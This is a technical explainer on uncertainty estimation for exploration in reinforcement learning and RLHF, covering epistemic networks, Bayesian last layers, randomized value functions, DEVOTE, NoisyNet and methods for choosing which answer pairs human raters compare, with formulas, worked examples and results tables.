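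Training minimises the usual loss averaged over random values of z. For numerical rewards, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, use

L = average over data and z of (f(x, z) + g(x, z) − y)²

where f is now the whole trainable part, g is the fixed prior and y is the observed target. For human choices, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, replace the squared error with the Bradley-Terry penalty. They also penalise distance from the starting weights, which keeps the functions for different indices apart. Their network was a set of ten small heads on a frozen language model, and they weakened the penalty as data accumulated.

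The squared loss uses the same target y for every index z, without the added noise in the exact derivation. In the slot machine example, leaving out the noise on the rewards would reduce the variance of the sample from 0.25 to 0.0625. A flexible network with no penalty could fit the three rewards equally well for every z, and its predictions would then not vary with z, even though three noisy rewards give only a rough estimate of the average. To avoid this, a developer can give each index its own noise or its own resample of the data.

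The design of the prior also matters. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) added epinets to GFlowNets, which build objects step by step and learn to produce each with a probability proportional to its reward. On a 16 by 16 grid with four separate high-reward regions, a GFlowNet with a standard epinet had about as high an error after 32,000 sampled paths as one without an epinet. A variant that picked one of the fixed prior networks at random, instead of adding them all up, found all four regions.

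### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer has no ensemble. The developer freezes the language model, takes its embedding h of each answer, and predicts the reward as a weighted sum θᵀh. Because only the weights θ are uncertain, their posterior is approximately normal, with the best-fitting weights as its mean and H⁻¹ as its covariance. For human choices,

H = λI + Σ w (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers and λ is the precision of the prior. The factor w equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the rater's choice. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is

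u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h)

This has the same form as the novelty bonus that Tuyls and colleagues used, but here the matrix accumulates over all past comparisons. To sample a reward function, the agent draws θ from the normal distribution and uses the same θ for every answer.

Suppose there is one feature, λ = 1, and raters have made 100 comparisons in which the feature differed by 1. If the model gave each choice a probability of 0.5, then w = 0.25, H = 26, and an answer with h = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.20. If the probability was 0.9 instead, then w = 0.09, H = 10, and the uncertainty is 0.32, because a predictable choice provides less information.

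Developers often leave out w because it depends on θ, so keeping it would mean recalculating the whole sum after every update to the model. *RewardUQ* also uses the simpler version, in which each comparison adds one term to H. In the example, H becomes 101 and the uncertainty 0.10 in both cases, so the difference between them is lost.

The method takes little compute because it trains only one layer. Its storage grows with the square of the embedding's length, so an embedding of 4,096 numbers requires a matrix of about 17 million entries. The method doesn't account for uncertainty about the embedding itself. If the language model gives an unfamiliar answer nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, the formula produces a low uncertainty for it.

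In the *RewardUQ* comparison, the Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model affected the results more than the choice between these two methods.

### From one reward to long-run value

Randomized least-squares value iteration extends the noisy-data method to problems with many steps, where the agent needs a sample of the whole value function. Before each episode, the agent adds noise to every reward in its records and draws a prior value. It then works backward from the last step, where it fits the value of each action to the noisy rewards. At each earlier step, it fits the value of each action to the noisy reward plus the highest fitted value in the state that followed. During the episode, it takes the action with the highest fitted value.

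Suppose the noise on each reward has a variance of 1, and the agent has tried a final action once. With no prior, the sampled value of that action has a standard deviation of 1. The agent has also tried an earlier action 10,000 times, and it always leads to the state where the final action is the only choice. Averaged over those tries, the noise on the earlier action's own reward has a standard deviation of 0.01. But the earlier action's fitted value also includes the sampled value of the final action, so its total standard deviation is still about 1. If the earlier action led to that state only half the time, and otherwise to a state of known value, its total standard deviation would be about 0.5.

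The agent has to keep the same noise throughout the calculation. With fresh noise at each stage, it would be optimistic about the final action at some stages and pessimistic at others. These errors would partly cancel, so fewer episodes would begin with a strong reason to head for the unfamiliar action.

A tempting shortcut is to learn a mean and a standard deviation for each value separately. Osband and colleagues showed that this can erase the uncertainty. Suppose the later value has mean m and standard deviation s, and training fits a mean μ and standard deviation σ for the earlier one by minimising the expected squared difference. If it treats the two as independent, that difference is

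(μ − m)² + σ² + s²

which is smallest at σ = 0, however large s is. Fitting complete sampled functions avoids the problem, because each function's earlier value follows its own later value.

Distributional reinforcement learning has a misleadingly similar name, but it learns the distribution of the rewards themselves. The spread of that distribution is aleatoric, so it can't replace a posterior as a guide to exploration.

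*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* proves a regret bound for the version that stores values in a table. With H steps per episode, X possible states at each step and A actions, expected regret over L episodes grows no faster than

H² √(XAL)

up to constants and logarithmic factors, averaged over a prior on possible problems. With H = X = 20 and A = 2, and ignoring those factors, the bound on average regret per episode falls below 1 after 6.4 million episodes. The proof uses a noise variance of 3H², or 1,200 in this case, although each reward is only 0 or 1. The noise has to cover uncertainty about where actions lead as well as about their immediate rewards.

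The neural-network version trains an ensemble of value networks, each with its own fixed prior and resample of the data. The agent follows one network for a whole episode. Each network therefore learns largely from actions that other networks chose, so its value estimates can become unstable or even diverge.

### DEVOTE

Value ensembles of this kind explore well in some environments and badly in others. To find out why, Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied three ways these ensembles fail and combined a remedy for each in an algorithm called DEVOTE.

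One failure is that uncertainty collapses between clusters of data. In a test with one input between 0 and 10, the training data formed three tight clusters of 50 points. Both a bootstrapped ensemble and an epistemic network with an ordinary random prior became confident in the gaps, where their predictions were wrong. The random prior networks were almost straight lines over this range, so when training cancelled them at two clusters, it largely cancelled them in between too.

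DEVOTE instead builds its prior from 1,024 random cosine waves. The developer sets a length scale ℓ, and the correlation between the prior's values at two points a distance d apart is approximately

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so cancelling the prior at one point has little effect on distant points.

Another test of the priors used eight standard regression datasets, with the middle third of each removed along one input. One measure was how often a model gave more uncertainty to a badly predicted point from the gap than to a familiar point; guessing would score 0.5. The other was the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error.

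| Method | Detecting gap points, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary random prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Cosine prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Cosine prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The cosine prior was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which helps exploration. But on the eight datasets, the plain ensemble's uncertainty matched the size of the errors more closely. A developer who wants to know how wrong a prediction may be has reason to prefer the ensemble.

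Another failure occurs when the agent learns long-run values. The value estimate is the sum of a trainable network f and the fixed prior g, and the usual method trains this sum to match the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Moving the prior terms to one side shows that f is in effect learning from a different reward:

r̃ = r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

where s and a are the current state and action, and s′ and a′ the next ones. If the true reward is 0, γ = 0.99, and the prior happens to be −0.5 now and 0.8 at the next step, f trains on a reward of 1.29. The random prior has leaked into the learning target as reward noise, and errors from one step then spread to the values of earlier steps.

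DEVOTE separates these signals by training three networks on different targets.

| Network | Target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Base, b | r + γ b(s′, a′) | Estimates the ordinary value, without the prior |
| Corrector, c | −g(s, a, z) | Cancels the prior wherever the agent has been |
| Propagation, q | γ (\|g + c\| + q)(s′, a′, z) | Adds up the uncancelled prior along future steps |

The quantity g + c is close to zero in familiar places and can stay large in unfamiliar ones. An earlier version of the propagation network used its signed value, so a future value of 0.6 and a later one of −0.5 would nearly cancel. Using absolute values instead makes them add up to 1.1 before discounting, and the researchers found that this improved exploration.

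To test the separation with the signed version, they froze a policy and learned only its values. The signed version gave better uncertainty estimates than the usual method at every length scale they tried on a task where a cart swings up a pole, but only at length scales of 2.5 or more on Cheetah, a running-robot task. Both methods still predicted values poorly in rarely visited states.

The third failure is that the networks stop adapting. The set of unfamiliar places changes as the agent explores, so the networks have to keep learning a new target. In a U-shaped maze, a growing share of the exploration policy's neurons became nearly inactive, and the agent stalled before reaching the second corridor. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets, which periodically mix the weights with new random ones, by default in equal parts every 250,000 steps. It resets only the propagation network and the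 exploration policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about reward. With stronger resets, the agent visited more of the maze. Inactive neurons do not fully explain the problem, however, because the agent still explored too little with a moderate reset that left almost no neurons inactive.

The complete algorithm trains one policy to maximise the base value and another to maximise the base value plus the uncertainty terms, averaged over the epistemic index. The second policy collects all the data, so DEVOTE explores with a bonus rather than Thompson sampling. Its corrector never uses the observed rewards, so if rewards are very noisy, g + c can reach zero before the agent has seen enough of them to estimate their average. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that the random-network bonus, which had mixed results across Atari games, relies on the same kind of prediction error.

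The experiments compared DEVOTE with four other methods, using five random seeds per environment. In three environments without reward, they measured how much of each one the agent visited. DEVOTE matched the best alternative on a 50 by 50 deep-sea grid after 500,000 steps, and beat all of them in a spiral maze and on Cheetah after 5 million. Thompson sampling with ordinary random priors did well in the spiral maze but gained little elsewhere. The random-network bonus helped on the grid and on Cheetah but failed in the maze.

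The other two environments had rewards that led the agent towards a dead end. In one, a four-legged robot in a maze earned reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall, and had to find a way round to collect a bonus of 2,500. In the other, a robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube but got no guidance towards the cube's target position. DEVOTE earned the highest return in both over 40 million steps. The random-network bonus was the only alternative that solved the maze, but with the arm it explored less than the baseline with no exploration bonus.

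Removing the soft resets did more harm than removing any other remedy in the spiral maze, while the cosine prior and the separated training mattered more on Cheetah. The results also depended on the length scale, which the researchers chose for each environment after trying four settings. The best was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah, and other settings gave noticeably worse coverage. A developer working on a new task would need a similar search, or some prior knowledge of how quickly values change between states. All five environments gave the agent a direct description of its state, so it is unclear whether the cosine prior would work on images, where the distance between two inputs is a poor measure of how similar the situations are.

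## Letting training set the size of the noise

A random prior network explores well only if the developer picks a suitable scale and shape for it. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) introduced NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights and uses gradient descent to adjust the size of that noise along with the network's other parameters. The method needs one network and a small change to existing code. It is unclear whether the noise ends up largest where the agent knows least.

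### The noisy layer

An ordinary network layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights w and adds a bias b, giving y = wx + b. A noisy layer calculates

y = (μʷ + σʷ ⊙ εʷ)x + μᵇ + σᵇ ⊙ εᵇ

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The ε terms are random numbers with mean zero, and training adjusts both the averages μ and the noise scales σ. If a weight has μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, and the draw is ε = −1.2, the network uses a weight of 0.2. The layer has twice as many numbers to learn as an ordinary one, but running it takes little extra time.

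With independent noise, every weight and bias gets its own draw from N(0, 1). A layer with 512 inputs and 18 outputs then needs 9,234 random numbers. Factorised noise needs only 530, one for each input and one for each output. The noise on the weight from input i to output j is

εᵢⱼ = f(εᵢ) × f(εⱼ), with f(x) = sign(x) × √|x|

and the noise on the bias of output j is f(εⱼ).

Fortunato and colleagues added noisy layers to three agents. DQN learns the long-run value of each action and takes the best one. Dueling is a version of DQN that splits this value into the value of the situation and the advantage of each action. A3C learns a policy directly, using many processes in parallel. DQN and Dueling used factorised noise, because drawing thousands of random numbers would have slowed them down, and A3C used independent noise.

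The developer still has to choose the starting scale of the noise. For factorised noise, the researchers used 0.5/√p in a layer with p inputs. If every input has size 1, the noise in each output then starts with a standard deviation of about 0.4, whatever p is. For independent noise, they set every σ to 0.017, a value they carried over from other tasks without tuning.

### When the agent redraws the noise

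One draw of the noise can change behaviour in many situations at once. Suppose one input to the last layer measures how close the player is to a ladder. A draw that raises the weight from this input to "climb" makes climbing more attractive near every ladder. Under ε-greedy, a random decision to climb one ladder doesn't affect what the agent does at the next one.

This helps with long sequences only if the agent keeps each draw for several steps. NoisyNet-A3C keeps it for a rollout, the short run of steps between two updates. NoisyNet-DQN and NoisyNet-Dueling draw again before every action, so each draw decides only one action, and this approach fails in the deep-sea problem. A developer can avoid this by keeping the noise fixed for a whole episode when the agent acts, while still redrawing it for each training step.

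### A noisy output layer for a reward model

NoisyNet adds noise to its value and policy networks, neither of which predicts immediate reward. The same kind of noisy layer could also be the output layer of a reward model. For RLHF, a frozen language model would turn each answer into an embedding h, and the noisy layer would turn h into a reward. Each draw of the noise would give a different reward function.

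The spread of an answer's reward across draws has a simple formula. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, give it for a noisy value network:

variance = Σ σᵢ² hᵢ² + σᵇ²

The formula assumes that each noise term has a variance of 1. With the factorised noise described above, each weight's noise has a variance of only 2/π, or about 0.64, so the formula overstates the standard deviation due to the weights by about a quarter.

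The noisy layer stores only one scale per feature, far less than the matrix that a Bayesian last layer needs.

When comparing two answers, the agent must use the same draw for both. Suppose there are two features with noise scales of 0.5 and 0.1, and the answers have embeddings (1, 2) and (1, 0). Leaving out the bias, their rewards have standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.50. The noise on the first feature affects both answers equally and cancels, so the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.20. With separate draws it would be 0.73. The noise on the bias also cancels in every comparison, so training on comparisons would never change its size. It would only add a meaningless constant to each answer's uncertainty, so a developer should leave it out.

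### Results on Atari games

Fortunato and colleagues compared DQN, Dueling and A3C agents with their noisy versions on 57 Atari games. The original DQN and Dueling agents explored with ε-greedy, and the original A3C used an entropy bonus. A score of 0 means random play and 100 means human level.

| Agent | Median, original | Median, NoisyNet | Mean, original | Mean, NoisyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
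| DQN | 83 | 123 | 319 | 379 |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 | 524 | 633 |
| A3C | 80 | 94 | 293 | 347 |

The median rose by 40 points for DQN, a relative gain of 48%. The paper's text mistakenly calls such relative gains "percentage points". For each game, the researchers took the highest score during training and averaged it over three seeds, which favors agents with erratic scores.

The noise helped little on the games that most need exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a human scores 4,753, the noisy versions of DQN, Dueling and A3C scored 3, 57 and 4. On Pitfall, every agent scored 0 with or without noise. On Venture, the noise lowered DQN's score from 319 to 97 and Dueling's from 1,433 to 815.

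Some of the large gains came on games that researchers class as easy to explore. DQN's score on Beam Rider rose from 10,564 to 20,793, and Dueling's on Space Invaders from 1,158 to 5,909. Better exploration may not fully explain these gains, because the noise also changes the loss that training minimises. Fortunato and colleagues say they did not separate this effect from exploration.

Later tests support a modest benefit from NoisyNet. *Rainbow* (2017) combined it with several other improvements to DQN, then removed them one at a time. Replacing the noisy layers with ε-greedy lowered the median score, with large losses on several games and small gains on others. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) found that NoisyNet did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge but always matched and sometimes beat ε-greedy on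 easier games. It gave the most consistent results of the methods they tested, although it was the only one they did not tune. They attribute this to training on the game's actual reward, with no bonus to distort it. Their larger test on 60 games also favoured NoisyNet.

### What the learned noise measures

The simplest possible case shows how training changes the noise. Suppose a reward model has one weight and predicts (μ + σε)x for an input x, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1. If the observed reward is y, the expected squared error is

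(y − μx)² + σ²x²

The second term is the loss that the noise adds. It is smallest at σ = 0, so training shrinks the noise, but only when x is not zero. A weight whose input has always been zero keeps its starting noise. The agent's predictions therefore stay noisy for features it has never seen and become steady for familiar ones, as they should if the noise represents epistemic uncertainty.

The problem is how fast σ declines. With a learning rate of 0.05 and x = 1, each training step multiplies σ by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, on average over the draws of ε. Starting from 0.5, σ falls to 0.061 after 20 steps, whether those steps reuse one observation or draw on a thousand. These figures are calculated from the loss, not measured on a real network. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the exact posterior for a N(0, 1) prior and rewards with a variance of 1.

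| | 1 observation | 10 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned σ after 20 steps | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Learned σ after 100 steps | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Exact posterior standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.032 |

After 20 steps, the learned noise is about 12 times too small with one observation and twice as large as it should be with a thousand. After 100 steps, it is far too small in every case. An agent whose noise vanishes this early may settle on a poor action.

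The noise can also shrink for inputs the agent has never seen. Suppose the two features have always been equal, with every input so far (1, 1). The data then give information about the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Training still shrinks both noise scales, to 0.061 after 20 steps, so the prediction for a new input of (1, −1) has a standard deviation of only 0.09. With a N(0, 1) prior on each weight, the exact posterior would give 1.41 no matter how many (1, 1) inputs the agent had seen.

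Training also shrinks the noise in NoisyNet-DQN's estimate of the current value instead of carrying uncertainty about later rewards back to it. This happens because NoisyNet-DQN draws separate noise for the current value and for the next state's value in its training target, so Osband and colleagues' result for separately learned means and standard deviations applies.

Fortunato and colleagues state that the distribution of the noise need not converge to an approximation of a posterior. They also thought training might remove the noise entirely, since some network without noise always minimises the loss. They tracked the average size of σ in the last two layers of NoisyNet-DQN on five games, and found that it fell in the last layer in all five games, but rose in the layer before in three of them and fell in the other two.

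The last-layer result fits the one-weight example. The rise in the other layer is harder to interpret, because noise there passes through the last layer's weights before it affects a prediction. If those weights shrink, predictions can become steadier even as the noise in a hidden layer grows. An average over a whole layer also cannot show whether the agent's predictions were noisier in unfamiliar situations.

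### Adding the missing penalty

In *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks*, Aravindan and Lee (2021) are more willing to interpret the noise as a posterior. They start from variational inference, a standard method that fits a simple distribution as closely as possible to the posterior. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. NoisyNet's loss is the same without the penalty.

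In the one-weight example with n observations, x = 1 and a N(0, 1) prior, the terms that involve σ are

nσ² + σ² − ln σ²

The first term comes from the prediction errors and the other two from the penalty. As σ approaches zero, −ln σ² grows without limit, so training cannot shrink the noise to zero. The minimum is at σ² = 1/(1 + n), which is exactly the posterior variance. The noise now depends on the number of observations, and once it reaches the minimum, more training on the same data doesn't change it. If the training loss is an average over observations, the developer also has to divide the penalty by n.

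Aravindan and Lee justify leaving out the penalty by noting that these agents train on millions of interactions, so the prediction errors outweigh it. This argument is reasonable for common situations, where the correct noise is close to zero anyway, but weak for rare ones. If a feature has appeared in only three of a million records, its weight should still have a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the penalty, training reduces that noise every time it replays one of the three records.

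Their own variant adds a small network that sets the size of the noise for each situation, so that the agent can act steadily where a mistake would end the game and explore where mistakes do little harm. They tested it on 11 Atari games, including eight chosen because they contain both kinds of situation, and it beat NoisyNet on most of those eight. But a dangerous situation may also be unfamiliar, so low noise there does not show that the agent knows what to do.

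A fixed multiplier does not solve the problem either. *UAV Trajectory Optimization via Improved Noisy Deep Q-Network* (2026), a paper on planning drone flights, multiplies every σ by a scale factor α. In the one-weight example, the noise then adds α²σ²x² to the expected loss, so a larger α makes the noise shrink faster. With α = 2, the size of the noise, ασ, starts at 1.0 instead of 0.5, but after two training steps it is 0.36, compared with 0.41 without the factor.

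### Noise set by a rule

In the same year as NoisyNet, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) tested a method in which a simple rule, not training, sets the size of the noise (*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*). The agent adds noise of a single scale σ to its policy's weights at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. If the noisy policy behaves too much like the original, the rule multiplies σ by a constant slightly above 1. Otherwise, it divides σ by that constant. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) still uses this rule with a constant of 1.01, so doubling the noise takes about 70 adjustments.

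The rule controls how much the agent's behaviour varies, so the noise does not fade just because training continues. The rule also does not measure how much the agent knows about each part of the environment, so the agent may get as much noise in a thoroughly explored part as in a new one.

Holding the noise for an episode clearly helped on some tasks. On two control tasks with very rare rewards, swinging up a pole and driving a car up a hill, the agent learned only with this method, because noise on the actions never led it to a reward. Across 21 Atari games, the method often beat ε-greedy, though it failed on Montezuma's Revenge. It even beat an ensemble on a chain of states where the agent had to keep moving right. Plappert and colleagues caution that this chain is unusually easy because the same action is correct everywhere, and they advise testing the method separately on each new task.

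### Tests on reward prediction

The Atari results concern long-run values. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) provides evidence closer to a reward model. It compares methods on contextual bandits, where the network predicts the immediate reward of each action. It does not include NoisyNet, but it tests a close relative, Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). Bayes by Backprop also learns a noise scale for every weight, but it keeps the penalty that NoisyNet leaves out. The table gives the average rank of the best version of each method on bandits built from real data.

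| Method | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 17.4 |
| Plappert's noise, set by a rule | 20.9 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 22.4 |
| ε-greedy | 23.2 |
| No deliberate exploration | 28.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 34.4 |
| Random choice | 51 |

Learned noise did worse than no deliberate exploration, even with the penalty. To find out why, Riquelme and colleagues applied Bayes by Backprop to a linear model, where they could calculate the ideal noise scales exactly. More training between decisions brought the learned noise closer to the ideal, but the two never matched. The amount of training mattered far more than whether the noise used the ideal independent scales or the exact posterior. The penalty gives the noise the right final size, but an agent that has to act before training finishes will use the wrong size. A Bayesian last layer avoids this because it computes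 its uncertainty directly from a formula.

The paper also introduces a harder problem, the wheel bandit. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2 and the others usually give about 1.0, but in rare situations one of those others gives about 50. Most versions of Plappert's noise explored too little and did about as badly as no deliberate exploration, though one tuned version did well. The Bayesian last layer was probably the best method, with results almost ten times better than an ordinary network's.

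*Thompson Sampling via Local Uncertainty* (2019) questions whether uncertainty about weights translates well into uncertainty about the reward in a particular situation, partly because the noise on each weight is assumed to be independent.

### When learned noise is good enough

Learned noise is a reasonable replacement for ε-greedy when rewards are frequent and simulation takes little compute. It adds little overhead and usually does no worse. Here its size does not have to measure uncertainty correctly, because the agent will collect plenty of data anyway.

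Long searches for a rare reward need more than learned noise. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes another way to get varied value functions from a single network and tests it on deep-sea grids of up to 50 by 50. The experiments confirmed that resampling needs a prior when every early reward is zero. NoisyNet has only its starting noise to serve as a prior, and training gradually removes it.

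The case against learned noise is strongest for a reward model whose uncertainty determines when to collect more human judgements. Developers may train such a model on the same comparisons several times, and each pass would reduce the noise without adding information. Ilhan and colleagues describe a similar risk for agents that ask a teacher for advice. If the teacher is absent early on, the agent may settle on a poor policy, its uncertainty will shrink, and it will ignore the teacher later. An ensemble or a Bayesian last layer is a better starting point for such a reward model. A developer who still prefers a noisy layer should include the penalty and check that the noise stops shrinking when training continues without new data.

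## Choosing which answers people should compare

In RLHF, each label is one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. At one minute per comparison, 200,000 labels take more than 3,300 hours of work. Producing the answers takes much less human work, because the language model writes them. A developer can therefore generate many answers to each prompt and use the reward model's uncertainty to decide which two a person should read.

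Comparing most pairs of answers would do little to improve the reward model. If two answers differ only in wording, raters will split about evenly no matter how many of them the developer asks. If one answer is wrong and the reward model already scores it lower, the model can predict which answer raters will choose. A label is most useful when plausible reward functions predict different choices.

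### Measuring disagreement about a choice

Suppose four reward functions fit the existing labels equally well. Each predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the first answer in a pair.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance across the functions | 0 | 0.125 |
| Expected information from one label (bits) | 0 | 0.40 |
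| Mean after a rater prefers the first answer | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In pair 2, the predictions differ from their mean by 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.5, so the variance is 0.5/4 = 0.125. A reward model that predicted only the mean could not distinguish the two pairs. Choice-variance selection, also called infomax, sends pair 2 to the rater.

The last row shows the effect of the label if the rater prefers the first answer. Each function's new weight depends on the probability it gave to that choice. The weights and mean prediction stay the same in pair 1, but in pair 2 the weights change from 0.25 each to 0.05, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.40, which raises the mean prediction to 0.75.

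Comparing probabilities avoids arbitrary offsets between reward functions. It also gives little weight to disagreements that would hardly affect the choice. If one function puts an answer 4 points ahead and another puts it 8 points ahead, their predicted probabilities are 0.98 and 0.9997, so the variance is close to zero.

### The Google DeepMind system

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied this rule to a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the current version of the model generates 16 answers, picking each token at random from the five most probable. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers, the system calculates the variance of the predicted choice across 100 reward functions. It then sends the pair with the highest variance for comparison.

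One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The researchers picked these pairs with the reward model's initial weights, so the 100 functions differed only by chance. At that stage the rule favours pairs of answers that the network represents differently. The rule can reflect gaps in the labels only after training begins.

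The reward model is a set of heads on a backbone, which starts as a copy of the Gemma network without its output layer.

| Part | Hidden layers | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Those of the Gemma model | Learns together with the main head |
| Main head | Two, each 1,024 units wide | Learns from every label |
| 100 differential heads | Two each, 1,024 units wide | Learn from every label, with the backbone frozen |
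| 100 prior heads | Two each, 256 units wide | Keep their random starting weights |

Each of the 100 reward functions is the sum of one differential head and one prior head, so together they form an epistemic neural network. The researchers report that the extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

All 100 differential heads learn from the same choices, without the added noise or resampling they would need to be samples from the posterior, so their spread may be too narrow. That does less harm here than in other uses, because the system only has to rank the pairs. If every variance were too small by the same factor, the system would still pick the same pair.

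The researchers call the method information-directed exploration. Unlike information-directed sampling, it does not weigh information against regret. A comparison costs the same whichever two answers the rater reads, so the system can pick the most informative pair.

### Training the language model

The system updates both models after every 64 labels. The main head alone provides the training signal for the language model. For an answer Y paired with an answer Y′, the signal is

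p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers Y. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A separate penalty keeps the language model close to a moving average of its recent weights.

The researchers call the small positive constant ε an affirmative nudge. Each pair enters training in both orders, so with p = 0.7 and no nudge, the two answers get signals of 0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they get 0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, the model improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The researchers do not explain why the nudge works.

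The language model also trains on pairs that no rater has seen. For each labelled prompt, the system adds a pair containing the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. It also takes 64 new prompts and uses the two highest- and two lowest-scoring answers to each. The system therefore asks raters about uncertain pairs but trains the language model largely on pairs with a wide gap in predicted quality. It treats those predictions as correct, so choosing better pairs for raters does not by itself prevent reward overoptimisation.

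### How much of the gain comes from exploration

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting and using labels.

| Method | Source of the answers | Pair sent for comparison | When the language model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Two random answers | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Model from the last retraining | Two random answers | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
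| Online | Current model | Random pair from 16 answers | After every 64 labels |
| Online with exploration | Current model | Highest-variance pair from 16 answers | After every 64 labels |

A model's win rate is the average probability that a rater prefers its answer to the original model's, measured here on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. With exploration, a model trained on fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

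In the researchers' plot of win rate against labels, periodic and online training both do better than offline training, and online training with exploration does best. The gap between the two online curves isolates the effect of exploration, because both methods choose from 16 answers generated by the current model. The version with exploration also has a larger main head, but a larger head did not improve the other methods.

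The gap between offline and online training has several causes. The online model gets labels on its own latest answers, its training signal includes the nudge, and it learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The researchers report only the combined gain, so we cannot attribute the whole tenfold saving to uncertainty.

Frequent updates also slow down data collection. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and raters must finish each round before the updated model writes the next set of answers. If a round took a day, the process would last about ten months.

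### Simulated raters

A simulator made all the choices in this study. It used a reward model trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than Gemma. The simulator scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a choice at random according to that probability.

The same simulator provided the labels and judged the final models, so the win rates measure how often the simulator preferred a model's answers. Its choices also follow exactly the formula that the trained reward models assume, while real raters' choices may not. The simulator in the group's 2024 study agreed with real raters on only 75.5% of comparisons in a standard helpfulness dataset.

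Real raters also differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing the rater and choosing the comparison as parts of the same design problem. The simulator has no careless or dishonest raters, so the study does not test this. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, accepts the gain within the simulator as solid but questions whether the scaling would hold with real raters, other prompts or stronger base models.

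### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. If b₁ is the exponent for exploration and b₂ the exponent for offline training, the projected gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

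The gain rises from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if b₁ is about 2.2 times b₂. If b₁ were 1.8 times b₂, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels, where the data end, to a billion, which is 5,000 times as many. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, but every method in the group's 2024 study appeared to level off.

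### Double Thompson sampling

In that earlier study, Dwaracherla and colleagues favoured a different rule, called double Thompson sampling. The system draws two reward functions at random and picks the answer that scores highest under each. If both picks are the same, it draws another function to choose the second answer. The rater therefore compares two answers that each have some chance of being the best.

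The rules can choose very different pairs. Suppose two equally plausible reward functions score four answers as follows.

| Answer | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The predicted choice between C and D has a variance of 0.145, compared with 0.015 for A and B. Choice-variance selection therefore picks C and D for people to compare, although neither could be the best answer. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B instead.

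In the 2024 experiments, a small Gemini model wrote 100 answers per prompt, and the trained reward model picked the best one. The language model never changed. Choice-variance selection did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to reach the level that random selection reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best method without uncertainty estimates, which tended to choose answers with high predicted reward.

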